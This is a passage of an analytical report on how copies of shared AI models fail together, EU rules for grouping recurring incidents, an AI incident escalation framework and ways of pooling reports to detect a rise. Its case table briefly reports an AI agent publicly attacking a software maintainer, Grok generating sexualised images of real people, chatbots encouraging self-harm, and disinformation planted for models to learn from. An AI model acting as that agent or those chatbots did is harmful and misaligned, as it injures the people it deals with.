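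The results for shared foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks) were mixed. Image models built on a shared foundation model, CLIP, failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training kept the models from picking up quirks of the small dataset. For both images and text, failures were more uniform when developers left the foundation model's weights alone and trained only a simple classifier on top than when they retrained all the weights. Many deployers of today's language models also leave the weights alone, so the results from training only a classifier are probably the better guide to how those deployments fail, but the models tested were small by current standards.

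### Do models from different developers fail alike?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even models that appear independent may share vulnerabilities, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. The largest test of this is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's HELM (71 models) and one from Hugging Face (349 models). For each pair of models, it measured how often they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

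When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about 5 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added 2 points. On Hugging Face, company mattered more than accuracy.

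Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% isn't all error.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single oracle with some noise.

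That conclusion is too strong, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. If two people independently assigned a random probability between 0 and 1 to each toss in a long series of coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of 0.75, even though their forecasts were unrelated. Spiro contrasts his result with a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research. A fairer test would compare the models with individual people on the same 568 questions.

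Two other studies avoid this problem by recording only whether each answer was right or wrong. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, gave small open models questions about common misconceptions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models, including some of the strongest of the time, judge which of two responses was better. The table compares their results with those for numerical estimates.

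| Study | Task | Correlation within one model | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | choose the true answer from two | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | estimate a quantity | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Hossain and colleagues | judge the better of two responses | not reported | 0.42 between leading companies, 0.40 among three Gemini models |

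Whether two judges came from the same company made almost no difference for the leading models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Nobody has settled what causes this correlation. Begin and colleagues attribute it to preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one model they tested, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 before that stage to 0.80 after it. But when Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with a related method, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

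These figures can't go straight into the variance formula, because the researchers gave every model the same questions. The 1,200 organisations summarise different documents, most of which never contain the kind of sentence that triggers the fault. The correlation between a hospital's failures and a lender's should therefore be much lower than 0.9, even when they use the same model. It would depend on how often faults appear and how many organisations each one affects, which can't be worked out from a benchmark score.

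### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, think this may explain much of the evidence for monoculture. Their paper is partly a self-correction, since Nikhil Garg also worked on the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues.

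Any claim that models agree too much depends on an estimate of how much independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that an independent model would choose each wrong answer equally often. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face, with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. Under this method, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than expected. Some excess agreement remained on Hugging Face, where the models formed clusters that matched who had built them better than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that there is some monoculture among the Hugging Face models.

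Whether models appear correlated also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation appeared only when the analysis included other companies' models. If every model in a sample misses a question, the method classes the question as hard and doesn't detect the shared flaw. A population with a severe monoculture can therefore look as if it has none. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain away any pattern of agreement.

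Later studies have tried to account for question difficulty, but they haven't settled the matter. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and corrected for how tempting each wrong answer was. Average agreement was still about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the correction used each model's overall error rate, so it doesn't fully account for differences in difficulty between questions. Hossain and colleagues did adjust for difficulty, and the correlation between leading models on their main test barely changed. However, they measured difficulty by the mistakes of weaker models, which may find different questions hard. The strongest models also made only about 30 errors each on the 400 questions, so a few mistakes in the answer key could account for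 part of the overlap.

None of this casts doubt on common causes within a single model, because deployers of the same version have the same weights. It is still uncertain how far models from different companies share flaws, as opposed to failing on the same inputs because those inputs are hard. A patient who takes the wrong tablets is harmed either way, but for responders the difference affects whether a developer can fix the problem and whether another model would have done better.

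### If changing supplier doesn't help

If different developers' models fail alike, an investigator who looks only at customers of one model will undercount the harm. Gomez and colleagues allow for this by accepting similar behaviour across models, as well as shared technology, as a link between incidents. But no single developer can end such a problem by withdrawing an update, and there may be no update to withdraw. If several models have misread the same kind of sentence since their release, the harm has no sudden start and people may already consider it normal.

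Switching suppliers would help against a fault introduced by one company's update, but it would do less about a weakness that competing models share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. It concluded that using more providers does not address the main cause of correlated failure. Switching can also leave a customer on the same underlying model, because two vendors may sell products built on it.

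Deployers might instead use a second model to check the first. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time. For 98% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A hospital that accepts a summary because several models agree could be accepting an error they all make.

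A model of a quite different kind may be a more promising checker. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the independent evidence and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. However, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each scored 93% on their own.

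## Rules for grouping incidents that share a cause

An assessor who knows that copies of a model can fail together still needs a rule for which failures to count together. Financial firms in the European Union already have one for IT incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a 2022 EU regulation on the reliability of these firms' computer systems, requires them to report major IT incidents to their supervisors and defines an incident as either a single event or a series of linked events. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out when several smaller incidents together count as a major one.

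### The EU rule for financial firms

Under Article 8(2), incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- they occurred at least twice within six months
- they have the same apparent root cause
- together they meet the criteria for a major incident

A firm can group incidents while it is still investigating them, because an *apparent* root cause is enough. It must look for such groups every month. If it finds one, a 2025 regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025), requires the firm to report the incidents in aggregated form.

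For the third condition, the firm applies the ordinary test for a major incident to the whole group. The incidents must have affected a critical service, such as one that the firm needs authorisation to provide. In addition, either an intruder must have gained malicious access that could lead to data losses, or the group must cross at least two of the six thresholds in Article 9. Some of these are higher than in the consultation draft, the ESAs' *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2023). (The ESAs are the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets.)

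| Threshold | Final rule | Consultation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions (any one is enough) | more than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000; more than 30% of financial counterparts; more than 10% of average daily transactions, by number or value; any client or counterpart important to the firm's business objectives | 10% of clients, or 50,000; 10% of counterparts; 10% of transactions, or €15 million |
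| Reputation | media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would materially affect the business | much the same |
| Duration | more than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours' downtime in a system that supports critical functions | the same |
| Geographical spread | an impact in two or more member states | the same |
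| Data | damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements | the same, for critical data |
| Cost to the firm | more than €100,000 | €100,000 or more |

The ESAs knew that firms might need new systems or extra staff to track recurring incidents, and that supervisors might receive too many reports. They thought the benefits outweighed these burdens, partly because DORA already obliges firms to log and classify their incidents. The final rule still reduces the burden by exempting microenterprises and certain other small firms, and by requiring everyone else to check for recurring incidents only once a month. An incident can now count as major only if it affects a critical service. In the draft, this was one of three "primary" criteria, any two of which made an incident major.

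Other changes made the grouping rule broader. The draft had a three-month window, although the ESAs were considering up to 12 months for firms such as trading venues and credit rating agencies, which tend to have fewer recurring incidents. The draft also required the incidents to be similar in nature and impact. The final rule requires only a shared root cause, which suits AI better. A single fault in a summariser might make a bank refuse one customer a loan and overlook a fraud warning about another. Under the draft, the bank could have treated these as unrelated because their effects were different.

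### A lender's refused loans

In the invented example, the faulty update makes each of 400 lenders wrongly refuse an average of two extra applicants a month. If the refusals occur at random, about 59% of the lenders will have at least two in the first month, and about 91% will by the end of the second. The recurrence condition is therefore easy to meet, but the root-cause condition is harder because someone has to compare the summaries with the original documents and notice the same kind of mistake.

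Suppose a lender does notice, and has had 12 such refusals in six months. Twelve people are far fewer than 10% of its clients, and paying each of them $500 in compensation would cost $6,000, also far below the threshold. But the refusals could still be a major incident, because a refusal that takes more than a day to reverse crosses the duration threshold, and repeated complaints from different clients cross the reputation threshold. A single refused applicant can't produce complaints from different clients, so the lender would have something to report only because it grouped the refusals.

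This result has two problems. DORA's definition of an incident requires an event that compromises the security of network and information systems, and a lender could argue that a badly written summary is merely bad work. More importantly, the lender had one minor harm a month from faulty summaries even before the update. Six of those in six months could also last more than a day and bring complaints from different clients. The same reasoning would have made them a major incident when nothing unusual was happening, because the rule covers recurring failures whether or not they have become more common.

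### The cybersecurity version

NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, has a similar rule for certain digital businesses. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists cloud computing providers, data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks, among others, in its summary of the 2024 implementing regulation.

Article 4 of that regulation, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024), also requires at least two incidents within six months with the same apparent root cause. However, it combines only their financial losses. The total must cross the threshold in Article 3(1)(a), which Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives as a direct financial loss to the company of more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. For a company with a turnover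 of €2 million, the threshold is €100,000. Losses that the incidents are capable of causing also count.

None of the 1,200 hospitals, lenders and benefits offices in the example is a type of business on ENISA's list, but a cloud company that runs the model for them would be. The cloud company would count the $800,000 that people lose in the update's first month only if it had to reimburse them. If it did, it would probably cross the threshold within that month. The 800 patients who feel ill for a day would not count under Article 4, because their illness is not a financial loss to the company.

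### One organisation at a time

DORA and NIS2 both require an organisation to add up its own incidents, but neither requires anyone to add up incidents across organisations. The European Commission justifies grouping on the grounds that recurring incidents can reveal weaknesses in a firm's procedures for managing incidents and risks. But when 400 firms each have the same failure once, the weakness is more likely to be in something they all bought.

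The rules handle this second situation badly. If 400 lenders each had one identical failure, no lender would have a repeat to group. If each lender lost €90,000 to repeated failures, the losses would total €36 million, but no lender would cross the cost threshold.

Supervisors could still spot the connection, because when a major incident has a root cause in another member state, or significantly affects clients or a shared supplier there, that state's authorities receive the full details without anonymisation. The ESAs wanted this so that authorities could recognise contagion more easily. But the authorities receive only incidents that are already major within one firm, and the grouping rule doesn't require them to add those together. Financial supervisors also would not normally receive a hospital's complaints about the same model.

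A supervisor could apply the same three conditions to reports from many firms, but would need to change the thresholds. The extra refusals cost applicants $400,000 in the first month across all 400 lenders, which is well over the €100,000 threshold but averages only $1,000 per lender. Totals for a whole industry would constantly exceed a threshold designed for one firm.

### Three kinds of shared cause

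Gomez and colleagues propose a rule for AI that does cross organisational boundaries. It is one of the eight criteria in their escalation framework. The assessor checks whether a new incident has the same root cause as an earlier incident or near miss, and whether the two fall within a set number of days. The number depends on what they share:

| Kind of root cause | What the incidents share | Example | Window |
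|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | a model, a training dataset, a software interface or another upstream component | two products built on one faulty model | about 30 days |
| Contextual | a way of deploying AI, a design for interacting with users, or an affected population, across different systems | several companion chatbots that encourage dependence | about 60 days |
| Capability | a behaviour that arises independently in different models | several models that flatter users or invent facts | about 90 days |

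The length of each time window reflects how quickly evidence is likely to build up. A fault in shared infrastructure can cause many failures almost at once, but a behaviour common to several companies' models takes longer to recognise because reports must first accumulate at each company.

If the assessor finds a match, she treats the incidents as a composite and applies the severity test to their total harm. When incidents match in more than one way, she makes a separate composite for each kind of cause, and the most severe one determines what happens next.

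Gomez and colleagues borrowed from several existing systems, including the AI Incident Database's category of variants and Basel II, a set of international banking standards under which a bank may treat losses with a common root cause as a single event. Their grouping rules cover more than shared technology because unrelated models might manipulate people in the same way if developers train them by similar methods or design them with similar incentives. They also cite DORA, but in one place they misdescribe it as grouping incidents that share a root cause *or* occur within six months, when the law requires both. If either were enough, a bank would have to combine every IT failure it had in half a year.

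### The faulty update as one composite

The update in the invented example is a clear technical match. Once someone has traced the errors to the model, an assessor can combine the 2,400 extra harms from hospitals, lenders and benefits offices. Neither EU rule would allow this. The composite still fails the severity test because its highest severity level is 2, for the financial loss.

The result after a year depends on how the 30-day window works. Gomez and colleagues call it a "rolling" window, which could mean two things. It might only link each incident to the one before, so the composite could keep growing as long as the gaps between incidents stayed short. Or it might limit the composite to the harms of the past 30 days. If the average financial loss were $5,300 instead of $500, a composite that kept growing would reach level 4 within a year. A composite limited to 30 days would stay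 at about $8.5 million, which is level 3, and the severity test would never escalate it further.

The composite would probably reach international responders anyway, because the framework has a separate criterion for confirmed harm, however slight, in two or more jurisdictions. A single patient's case, confined to one country, could not meet that criterion, but a composite with patients and borrowers in several countries would. Grouping might therefore matter more for showing how far a fault has spread than for raising its severity score.

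That makes the criterion very easy to meet. Taken literally, it would cover two trivial errors made by the same model in France and Canada within the same month. A popular model probably makes such errors every day, so responders would need another way to decide which composites deserved attention.

### When the cause is unknown

Any rule based on root causes works poorly in the first weeks, when nobody knows the cause. A hospital might record its dropped "not" as a nurse's mistake, a lender might blame its loan software, and a benefits office might suspect a new clerk. Each explanation is reasonable, but they all differ. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that more than a third of recent AI incidents cannot be attributed to a known developer. An assessor can't check whether those incidents involved the same model.

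An assessor who doesn't know which model was involved can still make a capability match based on behaviour. If three reports all describe a summary that reversed the meaning of a sentence, that is a reason to group them. But the reports have to include this detail. A normal complaint log entry, such as "Incorrect summary, corrected", would cover hundreds of different faults.

The person who groups the incidents may benefit from keeping them apart. Under the EU rules, that person works for the firm that would have to file the report. The firm could record one root cause, "the summariser drops negations", as two, "misread bank statement" and "misread employment letter". Both descriptions would be accurate, so a supervisor would have to examine the underlying cases to see that they share a cause.

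### When the window is too short

Even when a fault causes 2,400 extra harms a month, a 30-day window would work only if people reported the minor ones. Suppose hospitals and other deployers report only serious cases, and one in 10,000 of the extra harms is serious. That would produce one report about every four months on average. The table gives the chance that another serious case follows within each window.

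| Window | Chance of another serious case |
|---|---|
| 30 days (technical) | about 21% |
| 60 days (contextual) | about 38% |
| 90 days (capability) | about 51% |
| six months (DORA and NIS2) | about 76% |

The window for technical causes is the shortest of these, so it would usually fail to link incidents caused by a fault in a shared model, which is the situation it was designed for. It is based on the assumption that a shared fault quickly produces many visible failures. That assumption is wrong for a fault that causes mostly invisible failures and an occasional visible one.

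Evidence can also arrive after a window has closed. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to reopen a window when an investigation links old incidents. A plan could avoid much of this problem by counting from the day someone discovers the link, or by keeping the window open as long as the faulty version is in use. Either change would make composites larger and require detailed records to be kept longer.

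### When unlike events end up together

Grouping can also combine incidents that have little to do with each other. The list of technical root causes includes "the same model", but one model can have many unrelated faults. Before the update, the invented model caused 1,200 minor harms a month through all sorts of errors. Read literally, the rule already groups those harms into a composite, and the monthly loss of $400,000 at the lenders and benefits offices puts it at level 2, even though nothing has changed.

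An assessor who counted everything the model did wrong after the update would record 3,600 harms and a loss of $1.2 million, which is level 3. The update actually caused 2,400 of those harms, which is level 2, so including the ordinary errors would raise the score by a level. Nuclear engineers' distinction between a cause and a coupling factor would help the assessor avoid this. The shared model is a coupling factor. It shows where a fault could have spread, but the assessor still needs evidence that a particular failure came from that fault.

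Capability causes carry a greater risk of this because the categories are so broad. Gomez and colleagues give, as one example, harm driven by hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. That group could include a lawyer citing an invented court case, a patient following an invented dosage, and thousands of other incidents every week. It might be useful for research, but it would never close, and responders would have no single repair to order.

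An assessor who uses very strict rules, grouping only incidents with the same model version, error and type of harm, will rarely combine unrelated incidents, but she will also separate the refused loan from the sick patient. One compromise would be to group loosely while investigating and strictly when adding up the harm. She can use a loose group to decide where to look for a shared fault without assuming that every incident in it had the same cause.

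### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their whole framework, including the grouping rule, on ten cases, most of them from the AI Incident Database. They chose the cases to cover a range of risks and to include difficult ones. For each case, they asked whether the framework would have triggered escalation, at which step, and what evidence would have been available at different times. They then changed some of the facts to see whether the outcome changed. "Escalate" means the case calls for international action, "alert" means other countries or developers should receive information or support, and "discard" means the case needs no international response.

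| Case | Grouped with other incidents? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | no | escalate |
| Grok produces sexualised images of real people without their consent | yes | escalate |
| Researchers find an exposed database of AI agents' accounts on the platform Moltbook | no | alert |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | yes | escalate |
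| An AI agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its code | no | alert |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot in which the role of AI is unknown | no | discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | no | discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to alert police to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | no | discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds an influence campaign across several countries | yes | escalate |
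| Kremlin-aligned websites plant disinformation for AI models to learn from | yes | escalate |

All four grouped cases ended in escalation. Of the other six, only the espionage case did, because it reached level 4 by itself. Hindsight weakens this evidence for grouping in the two Russian cases. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors linked the incidents months or years after some of them had happened. For three of the four database entries involved, there was no useful trace in any AI developer's systems. An assessor applying the 30-, 60- and 90-day windows at the time would probably not have grouped the incidents.

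The Russian cases also exposed a gap in the categories. A common adversary connects those incidents. Gomez and colleagues list a shared adversary as a contextual cause in their summary but not in their detailed rule, and in their plans for future research they say that the categories fail to capture such links.

### The Grok deepfakes

The case most relevant to many small harms involves Grok, xAI's AI system, which is built into the social network X. In January 2026, thousands of users acting independently had Grok create sexualised images of real people, including children, and post them publicly. According to Gomez and colleagues, it produced about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. They cite an analysis by the research group AI Forensics in which nearly 10% of the recovered content involved minors. Regulators in 12 jurisdictions opened investigations.

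Gomez and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how severe the combined harm was. In their discussion, they suggest that one image might be level 2 or 3, while millions of images on a platform with hundreds of millions of users reach level 4 to 5. Consistent with this, they observe that the severity test caught the case once they added up the harm. But they also observe that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category and escalated because it had crossed borders. Similarly, in the step-by-step record in their appendix, the composite is level 3 and escalates because harm had occurred in at least 12 jurisdictions.

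Level 3 is better supported. It comes from the record of the actual scoring, while "level 4 to 5" is given without a category and seems to be a judgement of how bad the episode was overall. Level 4 is also hard to confirm, because the published criteria for privacy require more than a million victims. At the peak rate, Grok would have produced a million images in just over six days, but many of them could have shown the same person. Gomez and colleagues list the total number of victims as missing data.

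Even after someone had added up the harm, the scale failed to register it, though regulators in many countries considered it serious. So the case doesn't show that adding up small harms gets them over the severity threshold. The scale had no category suited to the psychological harm, and it gave no extra weight to harm to children. Several categories were at level 3, but the framework cannot combine them. Gomez and colleagues conclude that their severity test hardly works for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. Their scoring of harm to chatbot users has the same inconsistency, with level 4 in the appendix but no category at level 4 in the main text.

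The Grok images are also a surprising choice for testing how to group incidents. They all came from one company's product, so the obvious link is technical, yet the appendix lists the shared causes as capability and contextual. The AI Incident Database had already recorded the whole episode as a single incident. The harm was also easy to see because the images appeared in public, whereas a complaint about a loan stays in a lender's files.

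### What ten cases can establish

Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the cases and judged the results themselves. Other assessors might have grouped or scored the incidents differently, as the conflicting scores for Grok suggest. Because Gomez and colleagues deliberately chose unusual and difficult cases, the five escalations out of ten can't be used to estimate how many incidents would escalate in ordinary use. To estimate false alarms, someone would have to run the framework on many routine incidents, including unrelated ones that involve the same model.

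A smaller problem is that the two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so they are not fully separate tests. Another is that the team discarded the Israeli targeting case because it was military, although their framework excludes no domain. They estimated its severity at level 5, the highest of any case they tested, so it would presumably have escalated if they had followed the framework as written.

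The test's stated purpose was to find where rules fail, and it still did so for the expired windows and the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues recommend further exercises with policymakers, developers and the public. These could usefully include a fault in one model that quietly affects customers in unrelated businesses, which none of the ten cases covered.

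## Collecting reports and detecting an abnormal rise

An assessor can only group incidents she has heard about. Some laws require companies to report serious harms, but when a patient feels ill for a day, the complaint usually appears only in one hospital's log. To notice that such harms have become more common, somebody has to collect reports from many organisations, with enough detail to compare them.

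### Who sees what

The information that would reveal the faulty update in the invented example is spread across several organisations:

| | Knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | how much each customer uses the model, and when each version went into service | what happened to patients, borrowers and claimants |
| Deployer | the harms that its own staff or clients noticed | whether other organisations have the same problem, or that the model has changed |
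| Sector regulator | complaints and serious incidents in its own sector | how much anyone uses the model, or what is happening in other sectors |

Complaints mostly start with the deployer. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll about faulty consumer products, in which people took problems to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, to the manufacturer 26% and to a government agency 10%. A patient who has a problem with a summary will complain to the hospital, provided she knows the summary exists.

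Developers could invite reports directly, but only six of the 11 company safety frameworks that Sidhu and colleagues reviewed clearly describe a channel for them. Automatic monitoring doesn't replace such reports. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents. Those incidents were failures in the providers' own services, which should be easier for a machine to detect than a wrong instruction to a patient.

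A developer, an outside body or a deployer could run a shared reporting system, and *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) compares these options. A developer has the best information and can fix the model, but it may define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. An outside body knows little beyond what the reports contain, though it can apply legal or public pressure. A deployer such as a hospital group can't change the model, but it can press the supplier to do so.

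The EU's reporting duties don't bring the information together, because the reports go to different authorities and none of them has to combine them.

### Which version, and how much use?

A report that names only the product is of limited help. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that requires the model's name and version. They describe the European Commission's template as requiring the product's registration number and its software and firmware versions. A hospital could fill in that form correctly without recording the update, because the update changed the model but not the hospital's software.

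Counts also need to be compared with how much people use AI. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report harm and how much they use AI, as well as on how often that use causes harm. For example, they estimate that among US conversations in which people sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in 2.4 million of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million of about 12 million in 2025. The share that went wrong fell from about 60% to 33%, even though the number rose.

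These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The rest was too unclear to classify.

The trend looked much worse in an incident database, where their software found two relevant harms for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that each described many cases, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI.

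Mengesha and colleagues compare one period with another, so their method can't detect a rise that reverses within a period. If a developer released a faulty update in March and withdrew it in June, a comparison of yearly totals would show at most a slightly worse year. Quicker detection requires frequent data on use as well as harm, since harms could double only because customers were using the summariser twice as much. The developer or the cloud company running the model could see that increase in use, but a regulator could not. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues list the lack of such usage figures as an unsolved problem in AI incident reporting.

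### How other fields collect reports

Gailmard and colleagues compare 11 American reporting systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, aviation and data breaches. They recommend compulsory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They argue that broad reporting duties produce large numbers of poor reports and discourage companies from cooperating. They also recommend starting with severe events and widening the scope later, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did with its Sentinel programme.

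Under this design, only the voluntary channel would cover the 2,400 extra harms a month from the faulty update, and voluntary channels can miss many incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that collected reports of medical errors in New York. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap arises because the voluntary system covered only deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary harm. Even so, nobody could have used those 176 reports to estimate how common errors were.

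Voluntary reporting can work when people trust whoever receives the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than 2 million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim attribute its success partly to NASA running it, because NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and partly to rules that protect people who report from most penalties. American railways copied the model, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers might resemble the railways more than the airlines, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

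One compromise would be to require counts instead of reports. Each deployer could send a monthly count of corrected or disputed summaries, with the model version and the number of documents processed. A count wouldn't explain what went wrong, but it would take much less work than a full report and would be enough to detect a rise. But deployers would all have to count the same things. Dixon and Frase found that American states started from one standard list of serious medical events and then added, removed or redefined items, which made their figures hard to combine.

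The count could also include near misses, where somebody catches the error in time. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Staff catch many of the summariser's dropped negations, so their corrections would probably reveal the fault before patients' complaints did. Dai and colleagues report that one hospital system already collects clinicians' comments on its AI note-taking tool, along with the history of their edits.

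What the recipient does with the reports also matters. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. This process emphasises resolving individual cases, although researchers who analysed the complaints together have found worrying patterns. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), by contrast, look for side effects that appear unusually often across all the reports. Under the first approach, 400 lenders could promptly answer 800 complaints about refused loans without anyone noticing the update.

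Gailmard and colleagues suggest a central office that receives reports and forwards them to the right agency. The United States has one for oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. With a similar office for AI, a hospital would not have to decide whether its problem was medical or technical. The office would also need to keep and compare the reports, or the hospitals' and lenders' complaints would again end up in separate places.

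### What pooling adds

One hospital can't distinguish three harms in a month from ordinary bad luck. But suppose one in ten harms across all 1,200 organisations is reported to a central office. The office would receive about 120 reports in a normal month and 360 in a month after the update. If the reports are independent, the standard deviation of a normal month's total is the square root of 120, or about 11, so the new total is about 22 standard deviations above normal.

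More generally, suppose *N* organisations normally have *m* harms each per month, a share *q* of harms reaches the office, and a fault multiplies the harms by *k*. The excess, in standard deviations, is

(*k* − 1)√(*Nmq*)

Pooling works because the extra reports grow in proportion to the number of organisations, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. About 63 organisations would be enough to put the total five standard deviations above normal. If all 1,200 took part but only one harm in a hundred was reported to the office, the total would still be about seven standard deviations above normal.

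Pooling reports across sectors isn't always necessary. A health regulator that received reports from the 400 hospitals alone would get 120 in a month instead of 40, an excess of nearly 13 standard deviations. It could detect the rise by itself if it collected reports of minor harms, but it might blame the patient-record software because it wouldn't know that lenders had the same problem.

The figure of 22 standard deviations is too high because reports aren't independent. A bad flu season brings more patients to every hospital, and a vendor may add a complaint button for all its customers on the same day. By the variance formula for correlated failures, even a correlation of 0.01 between organisations' monthly counts would reduce the excess to about 6 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.1 would reduce it to 2, which might not justify an investigation.

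The office could allow for the correlation between harms in normal months by measuring how much past monthly totals varied, instead of assuming that the standard deviation is the square root of the average. This takes a few years of records from a period without a major fault, because a faulty update also makes harms rise everywhere at once, and that rise is what the office is trying to detect. Developers often replace a model sooner than that, so the office might have to use the variation measured for earlier models.

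### An alarm that runs every day

Monthly totals are slow to show a rise, and when a fault starts mid-month, the normal days before it dilute the total. Factory inspectors and public health officials often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small daily excesses over the expected level and signals a rise when the sum passes a set threshold.

In the example, the office would receive an average of 4 reports a day before the update and 12 after it. A simple CUSUM uses the midpoint, 8, as an allowance. Each day, the office adds the number of new reports to a running score and subtracts 8. If the result is negative, it resets the score to zero. With *x*<sub>*t*</sub> reports on day *t*, the score is

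*S*<sub>*t*</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*t*</sub> − 8)

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold chosen in advance. Here is how the score might develop if the update arrived on day 4:

| Day | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 (update) | 11 | 3 |
| 5 | 13 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |

Day 2 was busy, but day 3 was quiet and returned the score to zero. After the update, a typical day adds 4 to the score. With a threshold of 8, the alarm would sound on day 5.

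A lower threshold detects the fault sooner but causes more false alarms. If reports are independent and follow the usual random pattern for counts (a Poisson distribution), the trade-off looks like this:

| Threshold | Average time to detect the update | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 days | 47 days |
| 4 | 1.7 days | 2.7 years |
| 8 | 2.6 days | about 320 years |

Waiting an extra day is worthwhile here because the rise is so large. A smaller rise is much harder to catch. If reports went from 4 to 7 a day, an average day would still be below the allowance of 8, and the score would keep falling back to zero. The office could use a lower allowance, but it would need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and detection would take longer.

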